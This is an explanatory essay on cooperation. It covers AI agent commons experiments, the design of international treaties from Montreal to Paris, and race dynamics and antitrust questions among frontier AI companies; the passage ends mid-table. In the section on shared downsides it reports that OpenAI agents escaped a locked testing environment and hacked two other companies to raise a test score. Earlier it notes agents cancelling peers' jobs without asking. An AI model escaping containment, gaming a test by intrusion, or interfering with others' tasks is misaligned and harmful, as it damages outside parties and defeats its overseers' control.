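Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions and carries out tasks. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated a lake with 100 tons of fish, shared by five agents. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to the original 100 tons, so each agent could safely take 10 tons a month. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what the others had taken and could talk to each other. The researchers also simulated a pasture and a river that worked the same way. Most of the 15 models tested exhausted the resource within about two months. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, but only 33 per cent when a greedy newcomer joined. Talking reduced overuse, as did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more.

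Much more capable models still have trouble when each works for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios involving shared computing budgets, clinic appointments, group bookings and a queue for software changes. They compared teams with a separate agent for each user to a single agent that served everybody. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when the agents could talk to each other and 7 per cent when they could not. A single agent achieved 64 per cent.

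Inactivity and interference were bigger problems than greed. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some other models' agents often cancelled or cut back their peers' jobs without asking. Adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable work first improved the results, and teams of four or eight then did better than the single agent. In the clinic, where agents already had shared notes, most models' teams did at least as well without messaging. A clear procedure for booking urgent patients did help there.

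Agents can also leave a resource underused by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running one model, Sol, completed an average of 6 jobs when every agent saw the same information. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to about 5.1 when they all received the same number, so the agents benefited from the differences between their numbers.

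These experiments test rules that researchers supply more than they test self-government. The agents in *Worse Together* did not write the booking procedure or choose their leader, and they had no livelihood to lose if the arrangement failed. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a leader may not be available when people's agents happen to meet in a shared workspace.

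## When do states make agreements that work?

Governments have no leader who can assign them tasks. No international court can try a state without its consent, and no police force will collect a fine that a state refuses to pay. Political scientists call this lack of a higher authority *anarchy*. Governments have still signed tens of thousands of treaties and set up permanent organisations to run many of them.

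### What institutions do without police

According to a popular theory in the 1970s, international cooperation depends on a *hegemon*, a state strong enough to make rules and get others to follow them. The United States had been the hegemon since the Second World War. The theory implied that the institutions the United States had built would decay as its lead shrank.

Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that a hegemon makes institutions easier to create but argued that other states have their own reasons to keep them. He distinguished cooperation from *harmony*, in which each government's preferred policy suits everyone else. Villages that share a lake are in harmony if their boats don't get in each other's way. Cooperation is necessary only when governments must change their policies to fit one another's.

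The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could bargain their way to an efficient outcome if they had clear legal rights, full information and no bargaining costs. World politics meets none of these conditions. Starting from Coase's argument, Keohane concluded that institutions are worth having because they partly make up for the missing conditions, even if they cannot force anyone to do anything.

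Institutions help partly by making bargaining easier. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and few governments could negotiate every matter separately with each of the others. Institutions also collect information about who is keeping the rules, so a government that cheats on one agreement may find it harder to get the next.

Institutions can also link issues. Suppose one state would gain 5 from fishing in its neighbour's waters, and the neighbour would lose 2. The neighbour would gain 5 from using the first state's harbour, and the first state would lose 2. Neither will grant the other's request as a favour, but each gains 3 if they exchange fishing rights for use of the harbour.

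Keohane tested his theory on the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, importers rushed to build stocks and drove up the price for one another, and the agency did little to stop them. It did better in 1980, after war broke out between Iraq and Iran, by getting governments to discourage panic buying. But stocks were also much fuller in 1980, so it is hard to say how much the agency contributed.

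John Mearsheimer, a *realist* (a theorist who explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power), argued in 1994 that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little independent effect. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that their own theory also assumes self-interested states, and that governments would be unlikely to spend so much on institutions that made no difference. This spending shows that governments expect to gain something from institutions, but strong states might be using them only to preserve an advantage.

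### Different problems need different designs

Arthur Stein argued in 1982 that states build institutions to deal with both coordination games, such as ships passing at sea, and prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing. Duncan Snidal worked out in 1985 how much the difference matters:

| | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason to break the rule while others keep it** | None | Breaking it pays |
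| **What the institution must supply** | A clear rule and a way to revise it | Inspection and some response to cheating |
| **Effect of more members** | The rule becomes harder to abandon | Cheating becomes harder to spot and punish |
| **Hardest part** | Choosing a rule that everyone may have to live with for decades | Keeping to the rule |

An annual conference may be enough for states to keep their technical standards compatible, but they could discuss overfishing at the same conference for thirty years without reducing it. A treaty with inspections and penalties would waste money if no state had a reason to cheat.

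Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that writers on cooperation had paid too little attention to who gains most. He studied radio and satellites. Everybody loses when two stations broadcast on the same frequency, so states wanted a common rule. But countries that already had transmitters and satellites preferred first come, first served, while poorer countries wanted frequencies and orbital positions reserved for them. The poorer countries had some leverage, because they could cause interference and had equal votes in the International Telecommunication Union. They had little leverage over satellites that photographed their territory, and the countries that owned those satellites kept taking photographs without permission.

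James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When states value the future more, the deal is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

The three villages show why. Suppose they earn the baseline of 9 coins a season while they negotiate, and one village rejects the equal limit because it wants a third boat. Each season of delay costs it 3 coins (12 − 9). If the others give in, it earns 3 extra coins (15 − 12) in every season after that. Let *d* again be the value of a coin next season compared with a coin now. If the village is certain to win in the end, holding out for *m* seasons pays when

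3(1 − *d*ᵐ)/(1 − *d*) < 3*d*ᵐ/(1 − *d*), which means *d*ᵐ > ½.

For a village with a *d* of 0.7, it would be worth holding out for up to one season, and for a village with a *d* of 0.95, up to thirteen. The other villages can make the same calculation. If each expects the others to give in first, they may spend years without an agreement that would benefit all of them. Fearon found signs of this in trade and arms control negotiations, where costly standoffs are common.

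### Ten countries under one sky

A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that no party gains by leaving or breaking, even though no higher authority enforces it. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why environmental treaties have to be self-enforcing. Nobody can force a country to join, members can withdraw, and each country does best if the others protect the environment while it does nothing.

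Suppose ten countries share the same air. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. This is a small version of the game in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

A country that cut alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1, so no country cuts alone. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, which leaves it 6.5 above its baseline of zero and brings total welfare to 65.

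Now let some countries form a treaty group and choose whatever is best for its members as a whole. In a group of *k* members, one member's cut costs 3.5 and brings the members *k* in total. The group therefore cuts only if *k* is above 3.5, which means it needs at least four members. A country deciding whether to leave compares these figures:

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets |
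|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 | 9 | – |

If one of four members leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver loses its 0.5, so all four stay. If one of five members leaves, the other four carry on, and the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5. A member of any larger group also gains 2.5 by leaving, because it saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of its own cut. A fifth country won't join a group of four, since it would get 1.5 instead of 4. So four is the only size at which the treaty achieves something and nobody wants to join or leave.

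The four members then get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each:

4 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 = 26.

The countries get 26 of a possible 65. They also have a new quarrel, because every country would rather be one of the six.

Different costs give different results:

| Cost of each cut | Stable group | Total welfare with that group | Total if all ten cut | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 68 |
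| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 39 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 | 10.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 1.5 |

Nearly all countries join when cuts are so expensive that full cooperation would gain little. When cuts are cheap and full cooperation would gain a lot, two of the ten countries are enough to make the treaty worth keeping, and the other eight stay out. Wide membership can therefore be a sign that a treaty has little to achieve.

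Economists have questioned how generally the consensus about small groups applies. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that it rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits, and they analyse the problem without those formulas. Eichner and Pethig, in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, find that stable groups have at most three members in the basic model but can be much larger when countries trade fuel and other goods.

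Repetition doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because the threat to punish cheating may not be credible. If all ten countries would stop cutting forever as soon as one of them cheated, the cheat would gain 2.5 now and lose 6.5 a year afterwards. Even a country that valued next year's payoff at only 0.28 of this year's would keep cutting. But the nine others would each get 5.5 by carrying on without the cheat and nothing by stopping, so the cheat has good reason to think they are bluffing. In his 1998 paper, Barrett counts only agreements whose members would not want to call off the punishment. The number of countries that can then sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

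Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2016, using a model in which members also choose how long the agreement lasts. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, under which nobody invests much in clean technology. The threat of a short agreement is more believable than the threat of ending all cooperation forever, and it can keep a large group together.

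### Adding a trade penalty

Suppose that members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders. A country that leaves the group of ten still gets 9 from the others' cuts but loses some trade. If the loss is *L*, it stays when

6.5 > 9 − *L*, which means *L* > 2.5.

Any trade loss above 2.5 keeps all ten countries in the agreement, and they get the full 65. If every country believes the threat, they never have to carry it out.

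But the threat is weaker when fewer members make it. Suppose an outsider loses 0.4 for each member that stops trading with it. A country that leaves the full group of ten loses 3.6, because nine members stop trading with it, so all ten stay. An outsider facing four members loses only 1.6, so the treaty stays small. With six members the loss is 2.4, and with seven it is 2.8, which is enough to make the remaining countries want to join. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a coordination game, with one stable outcome at four members and a better one at ten. A clause that delays the treaty until, say, eight countries have ratified it can help them reach the better outcome, since no country has to cut alone before then.

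Restricting trade usually harms the members too, and the threat works only if they would accept that harm. Penalties can also push a country into a treaty that makes it worse off. If one of the ten countries gets no benefit from clean air, a trade loss above 3.5 would still make it join, but it would end up 3.5 below its baseline. The other nine could instead pay for its cut, which would cost them about 0.39 each for a benefit of 1 each, so all ten could be at least as well off as before.

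### The Montreal Protocol

Governments used both methods to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. In Montreal in 1987, they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They later agreed to stop using CFCs almost entirely. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

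Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and some of its export markets. Non-members could avoid the restrictions by showing that they kept to the same limits, so the rule targeted free riding more than non-membership.

Poorer countries got an extra ten years to meet the limits. China and India still refused to join until members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' additional costs of switching to other chemicals. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the American company DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

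The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that every country eventually signed. The ozone layer has been recovering since 2000. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization, as Wang reports for Xinhua in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026). The hole was well below its 1990–2010 average size for the second year in a row. Weather also affects its size in any single year, so the long trend is better evidence than one small hole.

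In 2016, members extended the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, agreeing to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) too. HFCs replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone, but they strongly warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all members have met their first targets. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the Fund has approved plans in 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million. The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

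The ozone agreement still allows factories to use some ozone-depleting substances as *feedstocks* (ingredients for making other chemicals), and more of these substances leak than governments expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Monitoring has already caught one serious violation. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to link much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government took action. Scientists may find it harder to detect another violation like this. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the world is losing its ability to track long-term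 recovery.

The Protocol fits Barrett's theory, but it does not show which part of the design mattered most, because the trade rules, the Fund and better substitutes all arrived within a few years of one another. Rich countries also had unusually strong reasons to act. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, Americans would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The trade rules and the Fund mattered more for countries that had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer or less money to spend on it.

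### From Kyoto to Paris

Climate change is a harder case, because greenhouse gases come from nearly all economic activity. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

The treaty had no trade penalty for staying out. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But governments had to negotiate the next targets too, so a country could demand a looser one or refuse any. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed but never ratified. Canada ratified, let its emissions rise far above its target, and announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

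We would expect both decisions from the ten-country example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits, almost the reverse of its position on ozone. These figures depend heavily on how one values distant climate damage, but they help explain why the United States led the ozone agreement and abandoned Kyoto.

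Governments tried a different design in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. The committee that checks compliance cannot impose penalties. Nearly all countries joined because they could choose their own targets. The United States nonetheless left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second withdrawal would cancel out about 0.1°C of progress in reducing projected warming.

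The latest official figures show how far the pledges fall short. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises UNEP's October 2026 report, which found that it is no longer possible to limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it. Even the best remaining path would see warming peak at about 1.7–1.8°C. These are the cuts in global emissions from 2025 levels:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
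| Current pledges, if countries keep them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The row for 2°C comes from UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). According to the summary, 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

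A second UN report, published six days later, gives a lower figure. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, UN Climate Change looked at the pledges of 154 countries, which produce 71 per cent of global emissions. These pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if the countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. The report compares this with a needed cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels. UNEP uses a later baseline, so the two reports' percentages are not directly comparable.

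Defenders of the Paris Agreement compare current warming projections with those made before it. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared for the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, says that some earlier projections exceeded 4°C, whereas current plans would lead to about 2.6°C if countries carried them out. This is a large improvement, but the agreement didn't cause all of it. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and many people would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty. Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, says in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that overall climate action has essentially stalled for five years. It expects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

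Governments never adopted the draft, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference ended without agreement on a closing "pact". Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises of money. Both write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and the EU could answer that a pact without those words was not worth having. Either way, the standoff resembles Fearon's model, because several unfinished items will go automatically onto the next conference's agenda and a government that rejects a deal this year can expect another chance to bargain.

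### Do states keep their promises?

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states keep most of their treaties most of the time. They thought governments rarely set out to cheat, and usually broke a treaty because its wording was unclear, because they lacked the money or officials to carry it out, or because economies took longer to change than the negotiators expected. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended reporting, technical help and discussion over sanctions, which they thought were costly, hard to organise and seldom useful.

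George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply because most treaties require little more than those states would have done anyway. They called the amount of change a treaty requires its *depth* and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. For example, the villages could sign a treaty limiting each of them to three boats, which everyone would keep but which would change nothing.

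The lake also shows what happens between the two extremes. If boats can fish part-time and any cheating sends all three villages back to three boats for good, the results are:

| Limit per village | Each village earns | Extra coins from cheating for one season | Lowest *d* that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boats | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 boats | 11.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 boats | 12 | 4 | 0.57 |

The deeper limit is harder to keep, as Downs and his colleagues argue, but the shallower limit of 2.5 boats still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. So states that can't enforce a strict treaty may be better off accepting a weaker one, as long as it changes what they do.

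High compliance fits both theories, so counting violations won't settle the dispute. A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that fully took part in the Kyoto Protocol complied, although nine had to buy emission credits to do so. But several countries met their targets without trying, because emissions in eastern Europe had collapsed along with communist industry in the early 1990s. The Paris Agreement may have a similar problem. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets that current trends would beat by a wide margin.

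A better test estimates what members would have done without the treaty. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries that signed were largely those already inclined to comply, and that much of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the data and still found an effect.

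In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol had reduced emissions at home by about 7 per cent, which suggests that the treaty did change behaviour. However, these countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and total emissions from what they consumed did not fall.

Knowing what brings violators back into compliance would also help. If Chayes and Chayes are right, money and advice should usually be enough, even when a treaty requires expensive changes. If Downs and his colleagues are right, compliance with such treaties should fall unless someone can punish cheating. The Montreal Protocol offers only mixed evidence. When Russia said in the mid-1990s that it could not stop producing CFCs on time, the other members helped pay to close its factories but also restricted its CFC exports.

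Canada's exit from Kyoto is harder for Chayes and Chayes to explain. Canada had a clear target, plenty of money and officials, and more than a decade to adjust. Yet it does not count as a violator in the usual statistics, because it withdrew before anyone could find that it had missed its target.

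## Do competing AI companies need shared rules?

Canada could join and leave the Kyoto Protocol freely, but antitrust law forbids many agreements between competing companies. In 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time, nevertheless said publicly that the industry should slow down together. A company that slows down alone to work on safety risks losing its place to a less careful rival.

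### Trading safety for speed

Years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled this fear mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on precautions. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

Each of *n* teams has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

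Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *h* raises its chance of winning by *h*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But if it would have won anyway, it is now *h* more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

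*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which means *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

(If this exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.) Two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race is as likely to end in disaster as in success. More teams or more enmity raise the risk of disaster. A larger *µ* lowers it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.3, giving it a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams take no precautions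 and a team that is far ahead can be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
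| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The order of the other two columns can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is low. For two teams with *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.2, the risk is 72 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 35 per cent if each knows both.

This may be a reason for AI companies to keep their results secret, but the teams in the model choose separately. Companies that want an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it, and Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such agreements require. An inspector could in principle confirm that a rival had finished its safety tests without revealing how capable its model was, but in practice someone who watches a company train a model will learn a good deal about both.

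Nobody can measure enmity between companies or say what value *µ* has, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases. The model also has a single finishing line, whereas real companies release one AI system after another, and it leaves out everyone who isn't in the race.

### Why customers and courts may not be enough

Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think this is because regulation, liability and customers have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. They argue that all three are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and the developers may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

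Liability also stops working when the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a company has $50 billion and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion of it. It would therefore turn down a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely.

Askell and colleagues admit that their argument depends on companies gaining a real advantage by coming first. In many markets, followers have done better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. If the same held for AI, companies would lose little by taking their time and would have less need for a common rule.

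They also point out that companies can face a prisoner's dilemma that is good for everyone else. In a price war, the companies would all be better off if they kept prices high, but customers benefit from the lower prices. So the case for letting AI companies agree to slow down rests on the harm that a race does to outsiders, as with factories that pollute a river. Showing that the companies would gain from the agreement is not enough.

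### Five things that make cooperation easier

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend two extra months testing a new model. A company does better to test if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *p* is its confidence that the other will test, and the letters stand for its payoffs: *a* if both test, *b* if it tests alone, *c* if it rushes while the other tests, and *d* if both rush. Askell and her co-authors use this inequality to pick out five factors. The first, *high trust*, is *p* itself. The other four change how much trust a company needs, as these made-up payoffs show:

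| | Both test | Tests alone | Rushes alone | Both rush | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 60% |
| More *shared upside* | **12** | 2 | 8 | 5 | 43% |
| Lower *exposure* | 10 | **4** | 8 | 5 | 33% |
| Lower *advantage* from rushing | 10 | 2 | **7** | 5 | 50% |
| More *shared downside* | 10 | 2 | 8 | **3** | 33% |

If the payoff for rushing alone were 12 at the starting point, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and testing would not be the better choice for any of them, however much they trusted each other.

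The shared downside became much easier to see in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Every AI company would face the consequences, whichever one had trained the agents.

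Amodei also thinks the shared benefit of slowing down has grown. He saw little point in the 2023 proposals to slow down because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or sabotage. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The benefit depends on companies using the extra time for that research.

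Exposure is still high. A company that tests for two months while its competitors don't may lose customers, staff and investors.

The advantage of rushing may be growing. Amodei writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A company that skips a pause therefore gets its product earlier and also has a better AI to help with its next project. Askell and colleagues had warned that very fast progress would make the race more like a game played only once. Among the three villages, the two-boat limit holds only if next season counts for at least 0.57 as much as this one. If AI companies had the same payoffs, and each saw an even chance that the race would end before the next round, that round would count for at most 0.5 as much as the current one and the agreement would fail.

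Trust is difficult because the companies cannot see one another's training runs and some of their leaders are openly hostile to each other. Elon Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, helped to found OpenAI and sued it in 2024. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to human-level AI before it did. But OpenAI would decide which projects were careful enough, so competitors can't rely on the promise.

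### The employees' statement

A week after OpenAI revealed the escape, staff at the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

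The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not say when it should be used, which helps explain why so many people could sign. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

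John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish *common knowledge* that coordination might be needed. Many signatories presumably already knew that colleagues elsewhere were worried. Once the names were public, everyone also knew that everyone else knew, which is one of Vanderschraaf's conditions for parties to be able to rely on each other. Schulman added that companies should start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

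OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this response in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments have to prepare before then. If they wait until they need to slow down, he thinks they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees and called for a slowdown now. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and to have outsiders confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

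1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Some banks already work with government supervisors in their offices in this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
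3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators would give its competitors a reason to believe Anthropic. They would also be essential to the second step, since no company would hold back for long if it could not tell whether the others were doing the same. But evaluators alone could not make a limit worth keeping. If an evaluator reports that a competitor has rushed a model, the other companies have a reason to rush theirs unless the competitor faces a penalty.

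Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major companies but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One of them, President Trump, rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

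### Is it legal to slow down together?

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them, as Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The four want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

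The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". This part of the law applies only when at least two parties agree on something. If Anthropic's staff find a problem and hold a model back for two months, Anthropic has agreed with nobody. If OpenAI sees this and decides to be equally careful, there is still no agreement. But suppose Anthropic offers to wait two months if OpenAI waits too, and OpenAI accepts. This deal would get the companies out of their prisoner's dilemma, because each could wait without being overtaken by the other. But it is also an agreement between competitors, so it exposes them to a lawsuit.

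It is doubtful that anyone struck such a deal in September. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The companies could say that four executives praised an idea in public but none promised a date or a limit. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs built their complaint from these public statements. Two of them are awkward for the defence. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

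If the companies did sign a detailed pact, they could not count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Judges might accept a common safety test more readily than an agreed speed of development, because each company would still be free to pass the test as fast as it could.

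There is also good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to innovate slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. They settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI companies could likewise slow the wrong things, such as the release of cheaper models, while research on more dangerous ones continued as before.

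### What government permission would change

Amodei said that the government need not take part in the companies' talks as long as it allowed them. How much protection this would give depends on the kind of permission:

| Kind of permission | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Informal encouragement from officials | Very little. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity from officials' tacit approval of their scheme |
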